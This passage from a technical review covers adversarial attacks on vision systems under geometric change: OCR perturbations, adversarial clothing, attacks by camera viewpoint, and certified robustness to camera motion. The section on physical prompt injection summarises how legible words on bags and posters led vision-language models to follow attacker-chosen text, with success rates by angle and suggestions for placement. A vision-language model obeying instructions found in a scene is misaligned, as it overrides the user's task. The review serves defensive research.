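Deng and colleagues included random scaling, a simple form of EOT, in the optimisation to help the pattern survive a change of size. When they shrank the screenshots to 60% of their size, CRAFT found about 29% as much text as before the attack. A 53° turn would also shrink the page's width to 60%, but it would leave the height nearly unchanged and add perspective. The scaling test therefore doesn't show how the pattern would perform in a photograph taken at an angle.

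### Printing and scanning

Song and Shmatikov also tried their attack on printed text. They optimised a perturbation of the word "superiority" over several scales, printed the result on an A4 sheet and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, which makes each pixel about 0.35 mm wide. Tesseract read the scan as "inferiority". The perturbation was about five times as large as in the digital attacks, and the word was visibly noisy.

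This is a single success, and the paper reports no success rate for scanned words. Tesseract returns no text when it rates an image's quality as too low, and in a test on 500 words it rejected more of them as the perturbation grew. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation strong enough to still work after printing and scanning, but weak enough for Tesseract to accept the scan.

Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, used EOT to make perturbations meant to survive printing and scanning. They trained two image-generating networks on patches of 100 printed and scanned pictures to imitate effects such as spreading ink and shifted colours, then added these networks to EOT's random transformations.

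The attacks targeted two systems, neither of which reads text. The first is a classifier that identifies which printer a page came from. After the altered pages were printed and scanned again, ordinary EOT fooled it on 5 of 20 documents, and EOT with the simulated printing fooled it on 14. The second system finds licence plates in pictures of cars. After the altered pictures were printed and photographed, the attack worked on 11 of 19 without the simulation and on 14 of 19 with it.

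Purnekar and colleagues also allowed larger changes when they used the simulation, so these gains don't come from the simulation alone. For the documents, the limit rose from 38 to 102 steps on the 255-step scale, and the mean squared change was about five times as large. For the licence plates, the limit rose from 16 to 48, but the mean squared change grew by only about 40%. The licence plate comparison is therefore fairer, though the difference is only three pictures.

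The optimisation for the licence plates included mild perspective distortions, but the test did not, because the prints lay flat on a table and the phone pointed almost straight down at them. Purnekar and colleagues leave other viewing angles to future work.

### The DeepSeek-OCR pilot

Some newer OCR systems are vision-language models that take a whole page and write out its text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, published a pilot study in August 2026 on one of them, DeepSeek-OCR, a model from 2025. Their attacker can submit pictures and read the resulting text but gets no gradients or probabilities. The attack changes pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 and measures how similar the new text b is to the original output a:

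similarity = 2M / (|a| + |b|),

where M is the number of characters in matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts. An attack counts as a success if it brings the similarity down to 0.05 or less without leaving the output empty. None of the nine English pages completed so far met this threshold. In separate runs on Chinese pages, attempts to produce a chosen text did not change the output at all.

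The pilot is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR is robust, because the threshold for a successful attack requires almost the entire text to change. If the model misread one sum of money on a page, the similarity would still be close to 1 and the attack would count as a failure.

The search was also very limited, with at most 181 queries per page. At each step, Sun and colleagues test the picture with each of four random patterns added to it and then with each subtracted from it, and estimate the gradient from the differences in the output. The number of queries per step is the same for any picture size, but the estimate is less accurate for larger pictures. If the loss is close to linear, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/d) for q random patterns and a picture with d pixel values. The cosine is about 0.001 for a one-megapixel colour page. It is about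 0.06 for GRAPHITE, which optimises a sticker's colours on a much coarser grid and used 126,000 queries on average.

On a demonstration page that was not among the nine, the attack made DeepSeek-OCR repeat itself. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their comparisons with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, so it is unclear whether this failure required an optimised pattern. They used only image files and excluded printing and scanning from the attacks they considered.

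### Tilted cameras and flattened pages

None of these five studies tested photographs of a page taken at an oblique angle, so there are few measurements of whether small text perturbations survive homographies. Scanner tests can't fill this gap because a flatbed scanner holds the page parallel to the sensor, and the only geometric changes are uniform scaling, a shift and perhaps a small rotation. Resolution and lighting are also nearly even across the page.

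A tilted camera records different parts of the page at different resolutions. The table gives the pixels per millimetre for the first section's A4 page when it is turned by 45° about its vertical axis and photographed from 30 cm with the same 1,000-pixel focal length.

| | Near edge | Centre | Far edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontally | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Vertically | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

A letter at the near edge is 1.7 times as tall in the photograph as the same letter at the far edge, and 2.7 times as wide. A phone with more pixels would record more detail everywhere, but these ratios would stay the same.

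Document-scanning apps often correct a page's perspective before reading it. They locate its four corners, solve for the homography that maps them to a rectangle, and apply it to the photograph. (The straightening step in ordinary OCR usually only rotates the page, so it doesn't remove perspective.) If the page is flat, this correction restores the letters' original proportions, but it can't restore lost detail. In the example, vertical stripes that repeat every millimetre on the page repeat every 4.2 pixels at the near edge of the photograph and every 1.5 pixels at the far edge. Recording a pattern takes at least two pixels per repeat, so after correction the stripes would be visible at the near edge and missing at the far edge.

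Flattening helps an attacker by removing most of the geometric variation, so the perturbation only has to tolerate small errors in the position of the corners, much as accurate cropping helped the stickers on stop signs. Most of Kurakin and colleagues' strongest fast perturbations survived such flattening, though the pages were photographed almost straight on. The extra resampling hinders the attacker, however, because it blurs fine patterns further.

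Tesseract's line recogniser applies the same filters all along the line and keeps one value for every three pixels. If the line shifts sideways by three pixels, the features of both the letters and the perturbation move by one position and otherwise stay almost the same. A small sideways shift may therefore weaken an attack on a line recogniser less than an attack on an image classifier, in which case blur and uneven stretching would be the main obstacles. Testing this would require photographs of clean and altered pages at several angles, read with and without flattening.

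### Legible words that mislead a model

In the second kind of attack, the words are large and easy to read, and the model recognises them correctly. It then errs by treating them as an instruction or as more reliable than the rest of the picture. The attack doesn't need a fine pattern, so resampling matters only once it makes the words unreadable. If the attack depends only on the words being read, it should work from roughly all the angles at which they are legible.

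In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested misleading words on ordinary objects, such as bags and posters, in a simulated city, a simulated indoor environment and photographs from a small ground vehicle. They gave the models tasks such as answering questions or choosing a direction. The attacker knew neither the user's question nor the model's parameters. By their account, an earlier attack called SceneTAP also worked after printing and photographing, but the attacker had to know the question in advance and choose words to suit it.

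An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained a word the attacker had chosen. A model that only quoted the sign while describing the scene could therefore count as misled, so the success rates partly measure whether the model read the words. Ten volunteers rated the text's legibility from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

The table shows success rates in per cent for the simulated city and for real photographs.

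| Model | City, 0° | 20° | 45° | 60° | Photos, 0° | 20° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 92 | 74 | 61 | 93 | 90 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 98 | 66 | 57 | 97 | 97 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 61 | 23 | 18 | 98 | 97 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini Pro | 98 | 95 | 71 | 52 | 99 | 99 | 71 | 9 |
| Gemini Flash | 88 | 76 | 63 | 52 | 95 | 94 | 82 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91 | 82 | 36 | 5 | 67 | 67 | 53 | 3 |
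| Human rating, out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Ling and colleagues claim "strong robustness across different viewing angles", even at 60°. Their results support this up to 20°, and in photographs the attack still worked more than half the time on every model at 45°. In the simulated city, the claim fits the results at 60° for GPT-4o but not for Llama, where the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 5%. In the indoor simulation, the rates at 60° were 76% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama. In photographs, the rate at 60° was no higher than 31% for any model. Ling and colleagues describe the photographic results as similar to the simulated ones, but the average rate over the six models at 60° was 41% in the city and 15% in the photographs.

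### Legibility to people and to models

The human ratings also fell with the angle, but the attack's success fell much faster. Volunteers gave the same rating, 3 out of 5, to text photographed at 60°, at night and from 4 m away. Averaged over the six models, the attack succeeded in 15% of cases at 60°, 86% at night and 60% at 4 m. The rating scale is coarse, but differences this large suggest that oblique text is harder for these models than for people.

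When Ling and colleagues rotated the words by 45° within the picture, the volunteers still rated them 5 out of 5. But success in the simulated city fell to between 36% and 61%, and GPT-4o's rate dropped from 92% to 43%. This rotation doesn't narrow or shrink the letters, so the loss probably comes from the models' difficulty with slanted text.

Turning a sign away from the camera also makes it smaller in the picture, and the tests with different text sizes help to separate the two effects. The object with the words covered 13% of the picture in the frontal view, and a 45° turn reduces this to about 9% if perspective is weak. In the simulated city, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time with a frontal object covering 9% of the picture and 74% of the time with the turned one. The rates for GPT-4 Turbo were 98% and 66%, so the slant itself seems to matter for these two models. Against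 the other four models, the attack succeeded no more often with the small frontal object than with the turned one (24% and 36% for Llama, for example), so the loss of size is enough to explain the drop.

Distance and angle also combine in ways that separate tests don't show. If a vehicle passes 3 m to the side of a poster that faces it, the camera is at least 49° from the frontal view once it is within 4 m of the poster. In photographs taken from 5 m, the success rates were only 5% to 36%, so words of the size that Ling and colleagues used would be too small from farther away and too oblique from nearby. Larger letters, or a poster placed straight ahead at a bend, would widen the range of positions from which an attack could work.

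Locating an oblique sign and warping it to a frontal view would probably help this kind of attack succeed. The warp would correct the narrowing and slant, though not the lost resolution, and the model might then read words it would otherwise have missed. Deliberately distorting the picture is a poor defence because it would also make genuine signs harder to read.

All six models date from 2024, so the angles at which the attack stopped working may not apply to current models. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many vision-language models can read upside-down text, which suggests that models may now read slanted text better too. If so, the attack would work at steeper angles unless developers also train the models to ignore instructions that appear in a scene.

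## Bent surfaces and solid objects

The homography model holds only if the surface is flat, the image has no lens distortion, and nothing blocks the camera's view of the surface. Distortion is the easiest problem to fix, because one calibration of the camera corrects all its pictures. Obstacles are harder to handle, because a branch in front of a sign covers different letters from each camera position, and warping a single photograph cannot recover the letters that the branch hid.

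Paper curls, signs dent and cloth folds. A homography still describes a dented sign well, but not a curled page in the hand, because the error shrinks with distance. If a point stands out from an otherwise flat surface by a height h, and the camera moves around the surface by an angle θ at distance D, the homography of the flat part misplaces the point by about f·h·sin θ / D pixels. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the first section, a 2 cm bulge and an angle of 45°, the error is 47 pixels, or about ten small letters, for a page 30 cm away. For a road sign, it is 2.8 pixels at 5 m and 0.7 pixels at 20 m, and less than one pixel at either distance once a classifier has resized the sign to 32×32.

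A homography cannot describe how the image of a solid object changes as the camera moves around it, because the movement brings a hidden side into view. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, no hidden side appears, and the first section's formula holds whatever the shape of the scene.

### The thin-plate spline

A thin-plate spline describes a smooth deformation by a set of control points whose positions before and after are known. The name comes from a thin metal plate, which bends smoothly when pins hold it at a few points. For a pixel p = (u, v) and control points p₁ to pₙ, the displacement in one direction is

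Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ cᵢ·U(‖p − pᵢ‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

The first three terms are an affine transformation, and the sum adds the bending. A program finds the coefficients by solving n + 3 linear equations. Of these, n require the formula to give the measured displacement at each control point. The other three require the cᵢ, the cᵢuᵢ and the cᵢvᵢ each to sum to zero, which separates the bending from the affine part. The program solves one such system for horizontal displacements and another for vertical ones.

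Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used this spline to design a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector. They filmed a moving person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and used its 128 corners as control points. To match the corners between two frames, they marked four points by hand, aligned the frames with a homography and paired each corner with its nearest neighbour. The spline then modelled only the deformation that remained after this alignment. They added these measured deformations to the random transformations of EOT and minimised the highest probability that the detector assigned to any "person" box.

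The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes. In the digital test, a program inserted the pattern into the video. The pattern for the shirt without the spline was designed using the usual EOT transformations. The last row gives results for an earlier patch designed for flat cardboard.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
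|---|---|---|---|---|
| With spline | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Without spline | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| Cardboard patch | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |

On real shirts, the spline raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. It helped most where the cloth folded most. Against YOLOv2, the success rate rose from 27% to 53% for a crouching wearer, but only from 51% to 54% at a busy crossroad. A shirt optimised for one detector fooled the other in no more than 13% of frames, with or without the spline.

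The attack worked well up to about 20° from the front and 4 m away, but success dropped sharply at 30°. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to parts of the pattern disappearing from view, which is plausible given the shape of a torso. If a print on a cylinder with a radius of 15 cm looks 24 cm wide from the front, turning the cylinder by 30° shrinks the strip at the far edge of the print to a fifth of its former apparent width. A flat sign turned by 30° narrows by only 13%.

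### Pixel displacements as the attack

In the shirt experiment, the deformation is a nuisance that the printed pattern has to survive. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use a deformation as the attack itself. They leave the colours alone and give every pixel its own small displacement, so that pixel (u, v) of the new image takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) of the original. The attack looks for the displacements that minimise

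L_adv + τ·L_flow,

where L_adv is low when the classifier errs and L_flow adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. Shifting the whole picture costs nothing under L_flow, while tearing neighbours apart is expensive. Bilinear interpolation makes the result differentiable, so the attacker can follow gradients.

A 299×299 image has 178,802 such displacements, compared with eight parameters for a homography, and the attack produces distortions that no camera or fold would. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that, for any weight τ, the displacements mostly shuffle pixels within small regions where the colour changes abruptly and preserve the overall shape. The effect is therefore closer to a pixel perturbation than to a change of view. However, people found the results more similar to the originals than those of ordinary perturbation attacks, according to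 *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If an attacker printed such an image, the print would be a flat object, and its fine displacements would have to survive resampling like any other fine pattern.

### ViewFool

To attack a classifier by changing only the camera's position around a solid object, an attacker needs views that nobody has photographed. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) obtains them from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network fitted to about 100 photographs of the object. The network returns a colour and a density for any point in space and any viewing direction. A program renders each pixel by adding up the colours along the pixel's ray through the scene, giving less weight to those behind dense matter. Sides hidden in some photographs therefore appear correctly if other photographs showed them.

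Let v stand for the camera's six pose parameters and r(v) for the rendered picture. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution p over poses that maximises

E[L(F(r(v)), y)] + λ·entropy(p).

The first term is the classifier's average loss over poses drawn from p. The second rewards a wide distribution, since nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed pose and the NeRF isn't an exact copy of the object. Backpropagating through the renderer would take over 300 GB of memory for one 400×400 image. The search therefore draws 50 poses per step, compares their losses and moves the distribution towards those with higher loss, which requires only black-box access.

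Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 computer models of everyday objects. ResNet-50 mislabelled about 19% of ordinary views, 54% of random poses in the permitted range and 89% of poses drawn from the distributions that ViewFool found. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 21%, 48% and 82%. ViewFool's distributions were broad, with a standard deviation of 22° in the angle around the object for ResNet-50, so the bad viewpoints form regions that a passing camera could easily enter. Many of the worst views show the object upside down or from directly above, and such views are rare in training photographs. Dong and colleagues judged the objects still recognisable but did not test this with volunteers.

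They also built NeRFs of eight real objects and filmed each one from around the computed viewpoint. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a toy school bus that it classified as a harmonica. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame, presumably because an orange looks much the same from all sides.

### Repainting a solid object

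Unlike *ViewFool*, *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects*, by Yao, So and colleagues, changes the object's surface texture so that the error occurs from every direction, as Athalye and colleagues did with their turtle. The paper reconstructs five objects from photographs, optimises the texture over evenly spaced views and tests it at every whole degree of altitude and azimuth, 64,800 views in all.

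With a training view every 3°, Inception-v3 mislabelled more than 99.9% of the test views of every object. With a view every 10°, or 1% of the total, the rate was still at least 99% for four objects and 82% for a teddy bear. Any wrong label counted, and the network already mislabelled 9% to 35% of the views of the unaltered objects. The attack's success rates aren't comparable with the turtle's, which required one particular label in real photographs, because these tests used renderings at a fixed distance and accepted any error. A solid object is easier to attack than a flat sign in one respect, because views from opposite sides show different parts of the texture, which the attacker can alter separately.

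### ImageNet-V and viewpoint-invariant training

Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 renderings from the viewpoints found by attacking ResNet-50 into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most labelled 70% to 80% of ordinary views correctly, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer pre-trained to fill in missing patches. Networks trained against pixel perturbations or with standard augmentation did badly, which agrees with the results for flat warps.

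Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, then trained classifiers on the bad viewpoints. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), alternates between searching for such viewpoints and updating the network on pictures rendered from them, mixed with ordinary photographs. Two changes made the search practical:

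- A faster kind of NeRF and a revised search cut the time per object from eight hours to three minutes.
- A mixture of up to 15 bell-shaped distributions replaced ViewFool's single one, because an object's bad viewpoints often lie in several separate regions.

They used 1,000 computer models of objects from 100 ImageNet classes and kept a tenth of them for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary photographs and on the worst viewpoints the new search found.

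| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| With random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| VIAT | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

The gains were much smaller on real photographs. On Objectron, a set of videos of everyday objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes and from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras. On ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual positions, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Neither dataset concentrates on the worst views, so there was less to gain, but part of what the classifier learns from VIAT may also be specific to renderings.

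On ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark of about 100,000 pictures, VIAT raised the accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer, from 24.0% to 79.3%. The improvement is probably inflated, because Ruan and colleagues rendered the benchmark from the same collection of 1,000 objects as the training set.

### Vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language models on ImageNet-V+, having them choose among class names without further training. The comparison below uses more ordinary views of the same 1,000 objects.

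| Model | Ordinary views | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 83.8% | 57.9% |

Larger models did better, but even the best lost 26 percentage points. The viewpoints came from a search against a different network, ViT-B/16, so a search against the models themselves would probably have found viewpoints that lowered their performance further.

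These results are from 2023, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The VLM-RobustBench tests of 2026 distort existing pictures but don't move the camera. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that receive an object as a cloud of 3D points, and finds that minor perturbations of the input can change their captions significantly. Neither work searches for the worst camera position around a solid object, so they don't show whether newer models have closed the gap found in 2023.

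### Real objects under camera shake and changes of pose

Ho, Leung and Sandström, in *Catastrophic Child's Play*, used photographs instead of renderings. They flew a drone around each of 460 objects from 23 classes and took 30 pictures while it hovered at each of eight positions. Pictures from the same position differ only by camera shake (tiny movements and some motion blur), while pictures from different positions show different poses. They kept only pairs that online volunteers had judged to show the same object, and started from a picture that the network labelled correctly.

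Three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 73.7% accuracy on the second picture after camera shake and 47.2% after a change of pose. When Ho and colleagues picked the worst of five pictures, average accuracy fell to 51.3% and 33.0%, respectively. Asymmetric objects such as telephones and radios caused more errors than bottles and bowls, which fits ViewFool's failure with the orange.

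The same experiment tested whether training on flat warps helps with solid objects. Accuracy after a change of pose was 45.1% with random affine augmentation and 47.1% with training on the worst of ten affine warps, so neither improved on ordinary training. Adding real photographs of other objects from all eight positions raised accuracy to 79.1%. Warping a picture of a telephone's front cannot reveal its back, so a network has to learn what the back looks like from pictures that show it.

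### How far the evidence on flat objects applies

A small enough piece of any smooth surface is nearly flat. On the 15 cm cylinder from the T-shirt example, the edges of a patch 4 cm wide lie only 1.3 mm behind its centre. If the camera is 3 m away and moves 30° around the cylinder, the patch's homography is wrong by about 0.2 pixels. For the whole 24 cm print, the edges lie 6 cm behind the centre and the error is 10 pixels. The earlier findings about blur, lost detail and the advantage of broad patterns therefore apply to each patch of a bent or solid object. EOT also works as before, except that splines or a renderer supply the views instead of homographies.

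The range of angles at which an attack works on a flat surface does not carry over to a bent one. Stickers on a flat stop sign still worked at 60°, while the T-shirt attack was already weaker at 30°, although the stickers targeted classifiers and the T-shirt targeted detectors. A test with flat warps also cannot establish that a classifier recognises a solid object from all sides. When Dong and colleagues limited their search to rotation in the image plane, shifts and changes of scale, the worst view they found fooled ResNet-50 for 85% of objects, compared with 98% when the camera could also move around the object. This difference may understate the effect of moving around the object, because the restricted search held the camera at an elevation 25° away from the one at which most of the objects look natural, and that starting view may have caused some of the errors.

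## Proving that a classifier is stable over camera poses

A test on photographs covers only the views that somebody tried. Since errors can lie between two angles that a network gets right, a finer grid of tests makes it less likely that an error goes unnoticed but can't rule one out. A certificate is a proof for a whole range. For an image x with the correct label y and a range B of pose changes κ, it establishes that

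F(G(κ)) = y for every κ in B,

where G(κ) is the image x after the warp that belongs to κ. The range is continuous, so no program can classify all its images one by one.

Verification methods replace the exact set of warped images with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the network gives the right label on the whole larger set, it does so on every warped image too. A failed proof doesn't show that the network mislabels any warped image, so the share of certified images is a lower limit on the share that are stable. A search for the worst warp gives an upper limit.

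### Linear bounds for rotations and other affine maps

The simplest larger set gives each pixel an interval of possible values. When a picture rotates, many pixels near an outline range from black to white, and separate intervals allow every combination of these values, including patterns that no rotation produces. Linear bounds are tighter. They confine each pixel to

aκ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ a′κ + b′,

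with its own a, b, a′ and b′. Because all pixels share the same κ, a combination that would need 1° for one pixel and 9° for another drops out.

DeepG, a method from 2019, computes such bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and fit the closest line that stays below all of them. Fit another above them.
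2. Calculate a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the gap between the line and the true value can change with the angle.
3. Use this limit to find how far the true value could cross the line between samples, and shift the line by that amount.

A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label.

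Cohen and colleagues replaced the slow parts of DeepG with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30° either way, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. This speed allows the range of angles to be split more finely. When they divided the 60° range into intervals of 6° and proved each one separately, they certified 86% of the images. With intervals of 1° they certified 98%, which is every image the network labelled correctly without rotation. Both runs used the same network, so the 12-point difference came entirely from loose bounds. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°, while the network classified 74% of unaltered images correctly.

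*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel's curve with several lines on each side instead of one. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper ones, so the bounds can bend with the curve. With two lines per side, the share of MNIST images certified for a small convolutional network under rotations of up to 10° rose from 20% to 48%. Most of the uncertified images reached the 30-minute time limit.

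Their results also show that a counterexample from a verifier need not be a real error. For a two-layer network and a small shear, the verifier reached a decision on all 50 images. With single-line bounds, it certified 20% and reported counterexamples for 80%. With two-line bounds, it certified 26% and reported counterexamples for 74%. Assuming both runs used the same images, at least three had counterexamples under the looser single-line bounds and a proof of stability under the tighter two-line bounds. Those counterexamples must have been images that satisfy the looser bounds but that no shear produces.

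### Randomised smoothing for camera motion

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of bounding its input. The new classifier applies many random transformations to the image, runs the original network on each result and returns the most frequent label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a slight change to the starting image can't overturn the vote. For transformations that simply add up, such as shifts, and for normally distributed draws with standard deviation σ, the label is safe for any shift shorter than

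(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 5 pixels, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 6.4 pixels.

Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly, so the program estimates them from random samples. As *TSS* (2020) explains, it uses bounds that hold with high confidence, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies only to the vote, which takes many passes through the network for each image.

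Interpolation causes a further difficulty because each transformation resamples the image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that rotating an image by 10° and then by 5° doesn't give the same pixels as rotating it once by 15°, so they bound the interpolation error separately. In *TSS*, shifts add up exactly when reflection fills the gaps at the image border, but not when black fills them, because content that leaves the frame is then lost.

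*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to camera movement for any image classifier. Its views come from a point cloud, a dense 3D scan of the scene, so the scene needn't be flat, but it must be scanned first. Sampling takes a lot of computation because every random camera position requires a new projection of the scan. A follow-up, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024), reduces this computation by drawing the random changes in the image plane instead of in the space of camera motions.

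The same research group considered a probabilistic guarantee insufficient for safety-critical uses, because some certificates will be false. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, presents what it calls the first deterministic framework for camera motion, again using a dense scan. A simplified version became MetaRoom, a benchmark in the yearly competition for verification software. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark's networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025°. A hand-held camera moves much farther than this during a single exposure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes MetaRoom and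 explains that the benchmark bounds each pixel by a plain interval, which is probably one reason the ranges are so small.

### From a yaw angle to a position in the image

For flat surfaces, the homography replaces the scan. In a May 2026 paper, Durand and colleagues write the homography as an explicit function of the camera's pose and extend Batten and colleagues' method to it. They describe this as the first formal verification of projective transformations without a complex simulation or an explicit model of the scene.

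Take a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ (yaw) without moving. To fill pixel (u, v) of the new image, the program looks up this position in the original:

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ),
v₀ = y_c + f · b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ),

where a = u − x_c and b = v − y_c are the pixel's distances from the principal point. The first line is easier to understand in the equivalent form u₀ = x_c + f · tan(ψ + φ), where φ = arctan(a/f) is the horizontal angle between the pixel's line of sight and the viewing axis. Turning the camera adds ψ to that angle.

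For a focal length of 100 pixels and a turn of 5°, this gives:

| Column | Horizontal shift of the sampling point | Vertical distance from the centre line multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels left of centre | 9.3 px | 0.978 |
| Centre | 8.7 px | 1.004 |
| 30 pixels right of centre | 9.8 px | 1.031 |

Most of the change is a plain shift. The differences between columns, about a pixel horizontally and 5% vertically, are the perspective effect that affine methods leave out.

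The formula fails when ψ + φ reaches 90°, because the new pixel's line of sight is then perpendicular to the original viewing direction, where the original photograph has no content. Durand and colleagues report that the angle at which this happens was at least 72° for every pixel in their tests, far outside the ranges they certify.

### Bounds that hold between the sampled angles

The program reads the pixel's value at (u₀, v₀) by bilinear interpolation. As the angle grows, the value follows a curve with sharp bends, which the method has to enclose between straight lines. Durand and colleagues divide the range of angles in two, sample the curve in each part, and use linear programming to fit one line for the lower bound and one for the upper bound in each part.

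A line fitted below sampled pixel values may not be a valid lower bound, because the pixel's value can fall below the line between samples. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 at 0°, 2.5° and 5°. The best line below these samples rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the pixel's value dips to 0.1 at 1°, where the line is at 0.24, the line is 0.14 too high and a proof based on it would be invalid.

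Let J(ψ) be the height of the lower bound above the true value, so that J is positive wherever the bound is wrong. The method needs a limit L on how fast J can change:

L = |w| + |∂I/∂u| · |∂u₀/∂ψ| + |∂I/∂v| · |∂v₀/∂ψ|,

with each factor at its largest value over the range. Here w is the slope of the steepest line and I the interpolated image, whose slopes are differences between neighbouring pixels. The new part is the motion of the sampling point. For a homography, its speed could be unlimited because of the division, so Durand and colleagues exclude the critical angle and work out where the speed can be greatest. In the example above, the sampling point for the right-hand column moves at up to 2.0 pixels per degree. If it crosses from a black pixel to a white one, the value can change by up to 2.0 per degree on a scale from 0 to 1.

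Between two tested angles ψ₁ and ψ₂, J can't exceed

½ · [J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂) + L · (ψ₂ − ψ₁)].

If this ceiling is more than a tolerance ε above the largest J found so far, the program splits the interval and tests again. Otherwise it drops the interval. When no intervals are left, it lowers the bound by the largest J plus ε, and the lowered bound holds at every angle. With L = 2 per degree and ε = 0.01, the program would have to split down to intervals 0.01° wide in the worst places. If the whole 5° range were that difficult, it would need 500 of them, but it can usually drop most intervals much earlier.

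The program repeats all this for every pixel. For 5° rotations in the image plane, which the earlier method can also handle, Durand and colleagues' method took 7 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 88 for the earlier one, and 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 910. Its bounds enclosed up to 7% less area.

The last step is to give the bounds to VENUS, a verifier for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and everything else in the network is linear. VENUS writes the network as an optimisation problem, with one yes-or-no variable for each unit whose state the bounds leave undecided, and searches for an image within the bounds that the network mislabels. If no such image exists, the original image is certified. The search is complete, so it always reaches an answer given enough time.

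GeoRobust, a method from 2023, uses the Lipschitz argument differently. As Durand and colleagues describe it, GeoRobust applies the argument to the network's output and not to the pixels. The principle is simple: if the correct label leads by a margin m at one angle, and the margin can shrink by at most L per degree, the label is safe for m/L degrees on either side. No pixel bounds are necessary, but the proof is only as good as the value of L for the entire network, and a tight value is hard to obtain for a large one. (ManiFool, from the section on unaltered images, also handles homographies but only searches for counterexamples.)

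### The certified shares

Durand and colleagues took 100 test images from each of three datasets and used networks from the verification competition. The table shows the percentage of images that the network labels correctly and for which VENUS proved that the label can't change.

| Change of pose | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
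| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
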